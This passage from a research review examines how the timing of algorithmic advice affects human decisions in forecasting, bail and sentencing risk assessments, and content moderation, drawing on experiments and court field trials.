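Lim and O'Connor's participants held on to their own forecasts more firmly over time, but staff at a bakery business came to rely on an AI system for forecasting sales. Fahse and Schmitt (2023), in *Exploring the synergies in human-AI hybrids*, analysed more than 1.4 million forecasting decisions over 69 months. They found that staff quickly began to rely on the system and that forecast errors fell. Staff's overrides increased the error overall. The two studies may differ partly because the bakery staff were deciding whether to override a forecast, whereas Lim and O'Connor's participants were defending one of their own. The bakery didn't randomly assign whether staff made a forecast before or after seeing the system's, so its records can't show whether that order affected the results.

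The system was designed to reduce forecast error and therefore overproduction. But its forecasts fell over time, and sales fell with them, a drawback of relying on the system that the error figures did not reflect. Fahse and Schmitt conclude that the smallest forecast error does not necessarily bring the best result for the business.

Sales figures can hide this kind of loss, because a bakery can't sell bread it hasn't baked. Suppose customers want 120 loaves. If the system forecasts 100 and staff bake 100, they sell all of them and the forecast looks perfect. If a baker overrides it and bakes 130, she sells 120 and her forecast looks 10 too high, even though she sold 20 more loaves. A company that judges its planners' overrides against sales therefore needs to estimate the demand it didn't meet, for instance from the time of day each product sold out.

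## Experiments on when to show a risk score

Researchers studying algorithms in criminal justice have randomly assigned people to judge a case before or after seeing the algorithm's answer. This compares the two orders directly, whereas company records can't show which is better. The participants were online workers rather than judges.

### Predicting first and then updating

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports the largest comparison. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 1,156 people estimated the chance that defendants would miss court or be rearrested before trial, and 732 estimated the chance that borrowers would default on a loan. Each person gave estimates for 40 cases, in steps of 10 percentage points, and earned a bonus for accuracy.

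The experiment had six versions. In one, people never saw a risk score. In an algorithm-first version, they saw the score next to the description of the case. In the human-first version, they made an estimate from the description alone, then saw the score and estimated again. The other three versions were also algorithm-first, but one filled in the score as the default answer, one showed which features had raised or lowered it, and one revealed the outcome after each prediction.

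The paper subtracts the Brier score from one, so that higher is better. Converted back, with lower scores better, the results are:

| | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People who never saw a score | 0.250 | 0.243 |
| Algorithm-first | 0.226 | 0.198 |
| Human-first, first answer | 0.228 | 0.201 |
| Human-first, final answer | 0.218 | 0.187 |
| Risk score alone | 0.197 | 0.177 |

The human-first group gave the most accurate final answers in both tasks, but its lead over the algorithm-first group was tiny (d = 0.03 for defendants and 0.05 for loans). The p-values, 0.041 and 0.019, also appear to have been calculated as if each person's 40 predictions were independent, which would overstate the evidence. The two tasks did give the same ranking, which is somewhat reassuring.

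No group did as well as the risk score alone. About 32 per cent of the defendants in the experiment missed court or were rearrested, so someone who answered 30 per cent every time would have scored about 0.219, almost the same as the human-first group.

The human-first group's first answers were better than the answers of people who never saw a score (0.228 against 0.250 for defendants), although both groups had the same descriptions. Green and Chen think that people had learned to predict better from the scores on earlier cases. First answers improved over the 40 defendants, and in the loans task they improved sharply after the first case. About two-thirds of the human-first group's final advantage over unaided people in the defendant task, and three-quarters in the loans task, was already present in their first answers. This is good for accuracy, but it supports the worry that repeated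 contact with a tool shapes people's first answers.

People who gave their own judgment before seeing the score didn't learn when to trust it. How far they moved towards the score had no detectable relation to its accuracy, and they tended to rate the tool as more accurate when it had done worse on their 40 cases.

*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) found no gain from having people make a prediction before seeing the risk score. In the experiment, 531 Mechanical Turk workers each read descriptions of about 40 people sentenced in Pennsylvania. They estimated each person's chance of rearrest within three years and gave a yes-or-no prediction. They judged the first 14 people without a score and learned the outcome after each one. The feedback then stopped, and they were shown a score for each of the next 25. About half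 the workers had to answer before seeing it.

The yes-or-no predictions were right 57.4 per cent of the time in the algorithm-first group and 57.6 per cent in the human-first group. The tool was right about 66 per cent of the time. Always answering "no" would have been right 58 per cent of the time, because 42 per cent of the offenders were rearrested.

The probability estimates did differ, and the human-first group ended closer to the score. Its estimates averaged 18.8 points from the score at first and 13.3 points after revision, while the algorithm-first group's averaged 16.1 points.

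Fogliato and colleagues tested whether people who saw the score first would end up closer to it than people who saw it second, and concluded that people did not anchor on the score. There was some anchoring if the term means any pull towards a number already seen, because the algorithm-first estimates were closer to the score than the unaided ones. The pull was stronger on people who had answered before seeing the score.

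They suggest that people who had given their own view felt free to accept the tool's view, while those who saw the score first wanted to show that they weren't copying it. This resembles the push-away effect in the age-guessing experiments and counts against the worry that committing first makes people cling to their own answers. The human-first group gave the score a mean weight of 0.37. That may still be too little, since the tool was more accurate than they were, but showing them the score earlier would not have raised the weight.

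*The Effects of Mixing Machine Learning and Human Judgment* (Vaccaro and Waldo, 2019) tested for anchoring in another way, by altering the scores that participants saw. Participants gave higher estimates for the same defendants when the scores were high than when they were low. This shows that scores influence people, but not whether they would have more or less influence if people committed to their own estimates first.

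### When the algorithm is wrong

An average over many cases can hide opposite effects in the cases the algorithm gets right and the cases it gets wrong. To separate these effects, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) used a fictitious AI and chose which cases it would get wrong (*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*). Participants read witness statements that pointed clearly towards guilt or innocence, and judged how likely it was that a defendant was guilty. An answer counted as right if it agreed with the statements.

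In the first experiment, 150 people from Spain judged three cases. The AI's verdict, either a high or a low probability of guilt, was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. The participants didn't know its accuracy. One group gave their own judgment (high, medium or low), then saw the AI's verdict and confirmed or changed it. The other group confirmed or changed the AI's verdict first, then gave their own judgment with the verdict no longer on the screen.

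| Share of people who were right | Judged first | Saw the AI's verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: own judgment | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| AI wrong: confirming or changing the AI's verdict | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| AI right: own judgment, correct in both cases | 35.1% | 63.2% |

Seeing a wrong verdict made people's own judgments much worse, even after it had disappeared from the screen. Seeing right verdicts made them much better. (The last row is lower for the group that judged first partly because it requires two correct answers.)

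The middle row matters most for the defendant if the decision is whatever the person enters after seeing the AI's verdict. The group that judged first lost most of its advantage at this step. Its remaining lead of 9 points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.256), but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. A 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 points worse to 25 points better.

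Only 10 of the 74 people who had judged first and 15 of the other 76 accepted the wrong verdict. There were only three possible answers, so 32 of the 74 must have ended on "medium". Being contradicted by the AI seems mostly to have moved people to the middle answer. An organisation that counted only how often its staff accepted wrong advice would miss this harm.

The second experiment had 260 Spanish-speaking participants from several countries. It used nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three of them. Agudo and colleagues also replaced the three-point scale for people's own judgments with one from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18.1 on average, and people who had seen the AI's verdict put it at 28.2. When the statements pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the average was 79.8 for people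 who judged first and 70.8 for people who had seen the verdict.

Correct verdicts shifted people's judgments by only 2 to 3.5 points, and neither shift was statistically significant. Agudo and colleagues take this to mean that correct advice is less beneficial than it may seem. But the statements in this experiment were deliberately unambiguous, which left little room for a correct verdict to help. It might help much more in harder cases.

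Order again made no detectable difference when people confirmed or changed the AI's verdict. Of those who had judged first, 31.3 per cent were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 29.5 per cent of the others. These figures look low because people had to be right in every case. Someone with a two-thirds chance of being right in each case would be right in all three only about 30 per cent of the time. The first judgments used the 0 to 100 scale and the later answers used three categories, so we can't tell how much accuracy people lost between them.

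Collecting a person's judgment before showing the algorithm's therefore does not guarantee a better final decision. A court can lose the benefit of that first judgment by asking the same person to decide again with the algorithm's verdict on the screen. The wording of the second question may also matter. Agudo's participants had to confirm or change the AI's verdict rather than their own, which made the AI's answer the starting point even for people who had already given a better one. No experiment described here compares this wording with asking people to confirm or change their own answer.

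Agudo and colleagues propose that the person judge first, the AI offer a second opinion, and a separate auditor or committee settle disagreements. The hybrid confirmation tree works similarly. Agudo and colleagues' experiments support having the person judge first, but they did not test using an auditor or committee. They also compare accuracy at the confirm-or-change step only for cases where the AI was wrong, so the break-even rule can't be applied to those decisions.

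### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measured accuracy. A participant might put an offender's risk at 70 per cent, see a score of 40 and move to 59. Her yes-or-no answer is probably "yes" both times, so her accuracy on that measure doesn't change. But if the true risk is 40 per cent, her expected Brier score improves by about 0.05. Green and Chen used the Brier score, which registers such changes. Fogliato and colleagues compared the orders on yes-or-no accuracy, error rates and the AUC, which measures how well people rank offenders by risk. A small gain like the one Green and Chen found might not show up in any of these measures.

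A person's yes-or-no prediction can also disagree with their own risk estimate. In Fogliato's experiment, participants predicted rearrest for 26 per cent of the offenders whose risk they had put below 50 per cent, and only about a third always gave yes-or-no answers that matched their estimates. Participants who answered before seeing the score changed their yes-or-no answer in just 10.2 per cent of cases afterwards, although they often moved their estimates substantially. In a study that recorded only yes-or-no answers, the same people would seem much less willing to revise their judgments.

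In the first of three studies in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019), lay participants predicted whether each of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, would commit another crime within two years. They then saw a computer program's prediction and answered again. The advice had only a small effect, mainly shifting answers towards predicting no new crime. Answering first could help explain this, but every participant did so, and the study therefore can't show whether the order mattered.

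The stated accuracy of the advice is another possible reason for the conflict. Before each second answer, participants read that the program was right for 68 per cent of defendants. It seems to have been right for about 76 per cent of those they saw. It predicted 18 new crimes where there were 24, and three-quarters of its errors were crimes it had missed, which implies 12 errors in 50 cases. Reading the modest figure 50 times may have discouraged people from switching to the program's answer. Fogliato's participants read that the tool was well calibrated and used more information than they had. But in each experiment that compared orders, both groups had the same information about the tool, so that information can explain the conflict only if it changes how people respond to the order.

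The experiments also differed in feedback, as Fogliato's participants had learned 14 outcomes before they saw any score. In Green and Chen's experiment, participants who learned the outcome after every prediction began to answer 0 or 100 per cent more often, and their Brier scores for defendants worsened to 0.249, about the same as with no risk score. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that neither feedback nor paying people for accuracy made them follow the advice more, but paying them to follow it did. None of these experiments varied both feedback and order, so the role of feedback in the conflicting results remains a guess.

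Speed seems a weaker explanation. Fogliato's participants took a median of 10 seconds per assessment, but the researchers still found no sign of anchoring when they dropped answers given in under 3, 5 or 10 seconds. The human-first group answered twice for 25 of the 40 offenders and so spent longer on the task, an average of 14.9 minutes compared with 11.4 for the algorithm-first group. Green and Chen's human-first participants also answered twice, so their small advantage may come from a second look at each case rather than from the order. Agudo and colleagues, who had both groups answer twice, found no reliable advantage at the confirm-or-change step.

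The simplest explanation may be that the true average effect is small. In Agudo's first experiment, seeing the AI's verdict first changed people's own judgments a lot, but in opposite directions depending on whether the AI was right. Experiments that average over right and wrong scores would then find a small gain, a small loss or no effect, depending on how many of the scores were right.

### Race and the influence of a score

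The same score can also influence people differently depending on the defendant's race. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen asked 554 Mechanical Turk workers to estimate the risk of 25 defendants each, and showed a risk score to a randomly chosen group of them. When the score was higher than the average estimate from workers who hadn't seen it, those who saw it moved 68 per cent of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54 per cent for white defendants (p = 0.02). When it was lower, they moved about 60 per cent of the way for both. Green and Chen call these differences disparate interactions.

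The effect was small in percentage points. Scores above the unaided average raised estimates by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.076) unless the analysis counted every prediction separately.

Participants also gave estimates above the score for 30 per cent of Black defendants and 22 per cent of white defendants. Race was not significantly related to these departures after controlling for other characteristics, such as earlier arrests and convictions. Participants seem to have raised their estimates because of long records, which the score already took into account, and the Black defendants had longer records on average.

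Everyone who saw a score in that experiment saw it from the start, but they could choose how to use it. Of the 156 people who described their method, 79 started from the score and 58 formed their own view before considering it. The two groups were about equally accurate.

In the later experiment, which did vary the order, racial differences were smallest in the human-first version. When the score was higher than the comparison estimate, its influence differed between Black and white defendants by 0.07 in the human-first version and 0.38 in the algorithm-first version. These numbers aren't fully comparable, because Green and Chen measured influence from each person's own first answer in the human-first group, but from the average answer of people who had never seen a score in the algorithm-first group. A better comparison is how far the final answers departed from the score. The average departure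 was 2.3 points higher for Black than for white defendants in the algorithm-first group, and 0.6 points higher in the human-first group. Committing to an answer first may therefore reduce the disparity, though it was small even in the algorithm-first group.

Fogliato and colleagues could not replicate Green and Chen's finding. In their experiment, the score had about the same influence for Black and white offenders, including when it was higher than people's own estimates. One possible reason is that their tool used race as an input and Green and Chen's did not. They also set a much stricter significance threshold, 0.001, which Green and Chen's result would not have met. The effect is therefore uncertain, but not ruled out.

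People can treat Black and white offenders differently even when the score influences their predictions for both groups equally. Among offenders who were not rearrested, Fogliato's participants wrongly predicted rearrest for 60.7 per cent of Black offenders and 46.5 per cent of white offenders. If a court changed only whether people see the score before or after making their own judgment, most of such a gap would probably remain.

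### From lay predictions to judges' decisions

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues chose lay participants because judges differ in their experience with risk tools and in their attitudes to jailing people before trial, which would make the effect of advice hard to isolate. Agudo and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that lay people and professionals behave alike. Fogliato and colleagues also expect judges' predictions to follow much the same pattern.

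But the participants had little information beyond what the tools used. Fogliato's tool used everything in the descriptions and more, while Green and Chen's pretrial tool left out only race and gender. A judge can also learn things from the defendant and the lawyers that a tool doesn't use, and these experiments largely excluded that kind of information. All of Green and Chen's defendants had been released, so we can learn little from the results about people whom judges thought too risky to release.

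The participants' effort and incentives also differed from a judge's. Someone who spends 10 seconds on a stranger's file for a small bonus will never have to explain a mistake to a victim or an appeal court. Fogliato and colleagues excluded about 900 of the 1,438 people who tried their survey for failing an attention check, and many of the rest still answered very quickly. A judge who has to justify decisions in public may think harder before seeing the score, or may find it safer to follow the score afterwards.

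The most serious limitation is that predicting rearrest differs from deciding a sentence. Fogliato and colleagues compared their participants' predictions with real sentences in Pennsylvania, where the guidelines depend mainly on the seriousness of the offence and the offender's record. Each step up the state's scale of seriousness was associated with 63 per cent higher odds of a judge imposing incarceration, but only 5 per cent higher odds of a participant predicting rearrest. Among people convicted of drug offences, judges incarcerated 68 per cent of those charged with felonies and 21 per cent of those charged with less serious misdemeanours, although almost equal shares of the two groups were later rearrested (47 and 45 per cent).

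Risk matters more in a bail hearing than in sentencing, so experiments on prediction are more relevant to bail. Even there, a higher risk estimate need not lead to detention.

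## Risk scores in real courts

A judge who ignores a risk score may face public criticism if the defendant then commits another crime, and the score often comes with a recommendation. The online experiments reproduced neither pressure. Field studies include both, but they cover only judges who had the score before deciding and judges who had no score.

### How a score reaches a judge

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points system that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges deciding whether to release a defendant shortly after an arrest. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for its development. The PSA uses the defendant's age and eight items of criminal history, but not race or gender. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime.

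The scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own formula for turning the scores into a recommendation about release, bail and supervision. According to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), the judge receives a printout or computer file with the scores, the nine inputs, the past events behind those inputs, and the recommendation. The judge can check the inputs against the record, but sees the prediction and the recommended decision together.

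In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judicial officer called a court commissioner makes the decision at a live hearing soon after the arrest. The Madison Times' *Dane County Board Moves to Reform Criminal Justice System* (2016) reported plans for two county clerks to handle the assessments. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer also see the PSA, and its recommendation isn't binding. In the four Utah counties that Imai and colleagues studied, the judge made this decision online, without a hearing, after reading the charges, the police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes the PSA.

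Kentucky used a different tool, and its judges made pretrial decisions by phone. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) describes the routine between 2011 and 2013. A pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, added up the points on a checklist, and phoned a judge within 24 hours of the booking. The officer described the defendant and the alleged offence and said whether the risk was low, moderate or high, and the judge decided within a few minutes. From June 2011, a judge who wanted to override the state's recommendation had to give a reason, but a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

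A score can settle a case that the judge finds hard. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a Dane County hearing about a man with three pending cases and a missed court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail, and the public defender wanted him released without payment. The official in charge called it "a close call", ordered release, and said the decision would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". This account doesn't show what the official would have decided without the assessment.

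### The Dane County trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County. The commissioner and the lawyers had the PSA in a random half of first hearings. The trial therefore varied whether commissioners had the score, not when they saw it. Commissioners mainly chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying anything.

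Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Their counts give these rates of cash bail:

| PSA's recommendation | Cash bail, commissioner without the PSA | Cash bail, commissioner with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| All cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

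The overall rate hardly changed, because the PSA moved decisions in both directions and the movements cancelled out. This helps to explain why *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, an earlier analysis of the same trial, found little overall effect on decisions. (It also found suggestive signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.)

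Commissioners' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases when they had it and in 69.9 per cent when they didn't. On balance, providing the PSA removed fewer than 6 of about 30 disagreements in every 100 hearings. A court that knew only the 75.5 per cent figure might conclude that its commissioners were deferring to the tool.

The extra agreement did not make decisions measurably more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error: imposing cash bail on someone who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond, and giving a signature bond to someone who then caused trouble. The PSA made no significant difference to either. Following its recommendation in every case would have produced more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners' own decisions did.

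The trial's final report, summarised by Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, has similar results. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45 per cent received a signature bond when the commissioner had the PSA and 58 per cent when the commissioner did not. But the share of defendants with a new offence was almost the same in the trial's two groups (28 and 27 per cent). Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

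Griffin and colleagues' best guesses at an explanation are that the PSA separated high-risk from low-risk defendants poorly in Dane County and that bail itself did little to deter misconduct. They estimate that the bail decision would change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of defendants. If that is right, even a perfect forecast shown at the ideal moment could have prevented few offences.

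The two halves of the trial may also have become more alike over time, because the same people decided both kinds of case. What they learned from the PSA in one hearing may have affected their decision in a later hearing without it, as happened with first answers in Green and Chen's experiment. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges, built on the Dane County data, to examine how judges' own biases can distort the estimated effect of a score. A trial of human-first decisions would face the same difficulty if each commissioner decided some cases before seeing the score and others after.

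The county started providing the PSA in all eligible in-custody cases in January 2020, before the two-year follow-up had finished, according to a county memo (Clark-Bernhardt 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). This left no group of new cases without the score for comparison.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The missing outcomes of detained defendants, which researchers call the selective-labels problem, can make a tool look much worse than it is. Suppose a tool rates 40 defendants as high risk, the judge releases 10 of them, and the police rearrest 2. The tool looks poor because only 20 per cent of the released defendants were rearrested. But the judge may have released the 10 who had steady jobs and helpful relatives. If 18 of the 30 detained defendants would have been rearrested, the true rate for all 40 is (2 + 18) / 40, or 50 per cent. If 6 would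 have been, it is 20 per cent, and the court's records are consistent with either rate.

The same gap affects overrides. When a judge releases someone the tool recommended detaining, the court finds out whether the defendant stays out of trouble. It can't find this out when she detains someone the tool recommended releasing, so a judge who is harsher than the tool will leave little evidence about her mistakes.

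A randomised trial doesn't fill in the missing outcomes, but it can still show which group made fewer errors. Take two random groups of 100 defendants, with invented results:

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released and rearrested | 14 | 10 |
| Released and not rearrested | 56 | 60 |
| Detained | 30 | 30 |

Let N be the number in each group who would avoid rearrest if released. Nobody knows N, but because the groups are random, it should be about the same in both. Without the score, the judge wrongly releases 14 people and wrongly detains N − 56, for a total of N − 42 errors. With the score, she wrongly releases 10 and wrongly detains N − 60, for a total of N − 50. The score therefore prevents 8 errors per 100 defendants, whatever N is. N could be anywhere from 60 to 86, so the judge with the score may make as few as 10 errors or as many as 36.

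Ben-Michael and colleagues used this reasoning, which assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. A court could use the same reasoning equally well to compare human-first and algorithm-first decisions if it randomized the order.

Where courts assign cases to judges at random, researchers can also learn from differences in leniency, because people whom strict judges detain resemble some of the people whom lenient judges release. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes how Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used these differences to study bail in New York City. Stricter judges took their additional detainees from the whole range of predicted risk, rather than just the next-riskiest defendants. In simulations, releasing people according to an algorithm's predictions reduced crime by up to 24.7 per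 cent, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, the researchers had to try different assumptions.

### A second trial, in Utah

The Utah trial, which Imai and colleagues reported in June 2026, covered 9,855 first arrests and also randomised whether the judge received the PSA. Judges there were much harsher than the tool's recommendations. They set cash bail when the PSA recommended release in 52.7 per cent of all cases where they didn't receive it, compared with 46.1 per cent where they did. Receiving the PSA raised release without cash bail from about 18 to 24 per cent of cases.

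The PSA's recommendations tended to be harsher than the decision-makers in Dane County and more lenient than those in Utah, yet it raised agreement with its recommendations by almost the same amount in both places, 5.6 percentage points in Dane County and about 6 in Utah. Judges in both places kept most of their disagreements with the recommendations.

Whether Utah's change was an improvement depends on how harmful one thinks cash bail and new crimes are. Imai and colleagues calculated the results under many weightings of these harms. The more harmful they assumed cash bail to be, the more often decisions made with the PSA were preferable. They also criticise risk scores because a score estimates only what will happen if the judge releases the defendant. Two people may each have a 30 per cent risk of rearrest on release, but cash bail might reduce one person's risk to 10 per cent and leave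 the other's at 30. Both get the same score, though the case for bail is much stronger for the first.

### Kentucky and the value of cover

A Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011 recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. Judges already knew each defendant's risk level, and the tool and its predictions stayed the same. If a recommendation affects judges only by informing them, the law should not have changed their decisions.

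Albright studied about 131,000 decisions. Before the law, 32 per cent of defendants were released without money bail, although 90 per cent were at low or moderate risk. For low- and moderate-risk defendants, the recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points, an increase of about half. The relative effect was about as large for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. High-risk defendants, who served as the comparison group, showed no similar increase.

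Her explanation is that the recommendation gave judges cover. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature. In Albright's model, the judge compares the expected cost of each decision to herself:

- releasing: chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct
- requiring money: chance of detention × cost of detention

Suppose that, for a judge, requiring money has an expected downside of 1 and the blame for misconduct after release is 5. She releases anyone whose risk is below 20 per cent. If a recommendation of release halves the blame to 2.5, she releases anyone below 40 per cent. She now releases a defendant with a 30 per cent risk, although nobody's estimate of his risk has changed.

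Officials can also be blamed when a decision departs from a risk assessment. Albright describes calls to remove the Milwaukee district attorney after a man released on low bail killed six people. Critics pointed out that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

The results are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Judges also learned from the law what the legislature wanted and had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, and either could have increased releases even if judges didn't fear blame. If judges follow the recommendation because it protects them from blame, showing it later may not weaken its influence, since they can still point to it if something goes wrong. Recording a judge's first decision might weaken that influence, because a judge who wrote "cash bail" and then switched to release would leave evidence of her doubts.

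Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same risk scores, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants responded to it less. The effect of the law may also have faded. Megan Stevenson, who studied the same reform in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that judges changed their bail practices substantially at first but drifted back towards their old habits.

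### When judges overrule the tool

Something similar happened in Virginia, which introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003 to keep more low-risk offenders out of prison. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges used the tool at first but relied on it less over time. This contradicts the fear that people depend more on an algorithm the longer they use it.

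Virginia's judges tended to give young defendants more lenient sentences than the tool advised, and Black defendants longer ones. The longer sentences for Black defendants suggest bias. The leniency toward young defendants may be a reasonable disagreement about punishment, since youth raises the risk of reoffending but many judges also consider it a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that following the tool strictly would have reduced imprisonment, but with slightly more reoffending and relatively longer sentences for the young. They had to assume that imprisoned people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, which is doubtful if judges are good at choosing whom to imprison.

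Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail overrides in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), and used the random assignment of cases to deal with the missing outcomes. They found that about 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that the two groups seemed to differ in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The others were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether a defendant will cause trouble.

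The sample had 62 judges, so the successful group was very small. Still, the finding suggests that a single rule for all judges would be unwise. Giving every judge's first judgment the same weight would mix a few useful sources of private information with many poor ones.

Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, give some idea of how often such information affects decisions. They analysed 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, and looked for simple rules that would reproduce each magistrate's choices from court data. Depending on the magistrate, between 2 and 33 per cent of decisions fitted none of the rules that worked well. They read the records of a sample of these cases, and every case in the sample involved an error in the data, charges from outside the county, or a detail missing from the data. A magistrate's own reading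 of the file may be most useful in such cases, because a score calculated from the same data would miss the same facts.

For the remaining cases, small decision trees matched the magistrates' choices 75 to 100 per cent of the time, but always predicting a refusal would also do well, because the magistrates refused release on a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of all cases. The choices also depended heavily on the magistrate, which is a greater concern for anyone who wants to collect first judgments. Individual magistrates decided similar cases the same way 76 per cent of the time, but different magistrates agreed on similar cases only about 55 per cent of the time.

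### Agreement, reasons and independence

Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending, and they can change its result. They reportedly disagree with it in only 3.2 per cent of cases. Staff may be deferring heavily to the tool, but they might also have reached many of the same conclusions without it. In Dane County, commissioners agreed with the PSA in 70 per cent of the cases in which they never saw it. Without a comparable figure for RisCanvi, nobody can say how much of the 97 per cent agreement the tool caused. Staff also supply the assessments from which RisCanvi calculates the risk, so their own opinions are part of the result.

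American courts have tried to preserve independent judgment by regulating judges' reasons for a sentence. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that sentencing judges may consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A judge who considers a score must explain which other factors independently support the sentence, and the report containing the score must include a warning about the score's limitations.

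Loomis lost his appeal partly because the sentencing judge said the sentence would have been the same without the score. A judge can sincerely believe this and still be wrong. The same might have been true of the people in Agudo's experiments who had seen a false verdict. A provisional sentence written down before the judge saw the score would have been much better evidence.

### What a court can infer about asking first

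None of these field studies varied the order, but the two trials show roughly what would happen in the extreme case where judges in a human-first workflow never changed their first decisions. Those decisions should resemble the ones that judges in the trials made without the PSA. In Dane County, that would have caused no detectable loss of accuracy. In Utah, it would have meant about 5 fewer releases without cash bail per 100 defendants. The loss could be greater in a court with a much more accurate tool. This estimate assumes that judges take as much care over a provisional decision as over a final one, even when the score is about to appear.

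The trials can't show how judges would revise their decisions in practice after seeing the score. Experiments with lay people suggest that making an estimate before seeing the score may even bring their final estimates closer to it, but a judge who has announced a view in open court may be more reluctant to move. The trials also don't show whether judges would revise the decisions that need revising, which matters more than how many they revise.

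Live hearings make it harder to withhold the score at first. In Dane County, the lawyers receive the PSA along with the commissioner, and either side may cite it when arguing for or against bail. For the commissioner to hear the case before learning the score, the lawyers would have to argue without it and then get a chance to respond once it was revealed. Utah's online review would be easier to adapt, since the system could withhold the PSA until the judge had entered a provisional decision.

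## Reviewing automated content moderation decisions

A platform can withhold an algorithm's decision from a moderator more easily than a court can withhold a risk score from a judge, because moderators work on a screen and nobody argues the case in front of them. Whether the platform should do so depends on the moderator's task.

### Three tasks for a moderator

A moderator may be deciding on a post that a classifier has just labelled, hearing an appeal from a user whose post the platform removed automatically, or re-judging a sample of past decisions to measure how often the classifier is wrong.

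A moderator can learn the AI's opinion of a post before reading it. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulates the kind of review queue it attributes to large platforms. Software ranks tweets by predicted hatefulness and by the engagement they attract in their first ten minutes, and moderators start at the top. A moderator who knows how the queue works can infer that the top tweets probably scored high, even without a label on the screen. *ComplLLM* (2026), which includes an experiment on spotting toxic conversations, treats a bare "toxic" or "not toxic" label as the standard form of AI help. Both accounts come from researchers rather than from the platforms.

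In an appeal, the reviewer knows from the start that the platform removed the post, because the user is complaining about it. The platform can still hide the classifier's score and the rule it applied. It could also hide the removal by mixing in posts that stayed up after someone reported them and asking only whether each post breaks the rules. The reviewer would then have to read the user's complaint only after making a first judgment, since the complaint reveals the removal.

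A reviewer who re-judges a sample of posts to measure error should see each post and its context, but nothing about the earlier decision. The sample should include posts that the classifier left up, because people whose harmful posts stayed up have no reason to appeal.

### Judging tweets with the AI's verdict shown or hidden

In *Exploring the Use of Personalized AI for Identifying Misinformation on Social Media*, Jahanbakhsh, Katsis and colleagues (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers whether tweets about COVID-19 were accurate. Each participant had a personal AI that learned from their answers and predicted how they would judge other tweets. Participants judged 26 tweets to provide the AI's initial training data, then 26 with its predictions hidden, then 26 with its predictions shown. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers trained two copies of each AI from the same initial data,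 one for each of the later sets.

The 50 people in this analysis gave the answer the AI predicted 65.6 per cent of the time when they could not see its prediction and 74.7 per cent of the time when they could. Showing the predictions removed about a quarter of the disagreements, and the effect grew as people judged more tweets. The participants knew that the AI was only predicting their own answers, so they had no reason to think it was a better source on COVID-19 than they were. *Context, Credibility, and Control* (2025) cites another study in which AI credibility labels moved people's beliefs about news towards the AI's prediction, whether or not the prediction was right.

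This experiment compared seeing a prediction with not seeing one, so it can't show what happens when people answer first and then see the prediction. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues rejected that design because they expected people to keep their first answers, although in the risk-score experiments people who answered first did move towards the score. The tweets with visible predictions always came last, so practice or tiredness may have contributed to the difference.

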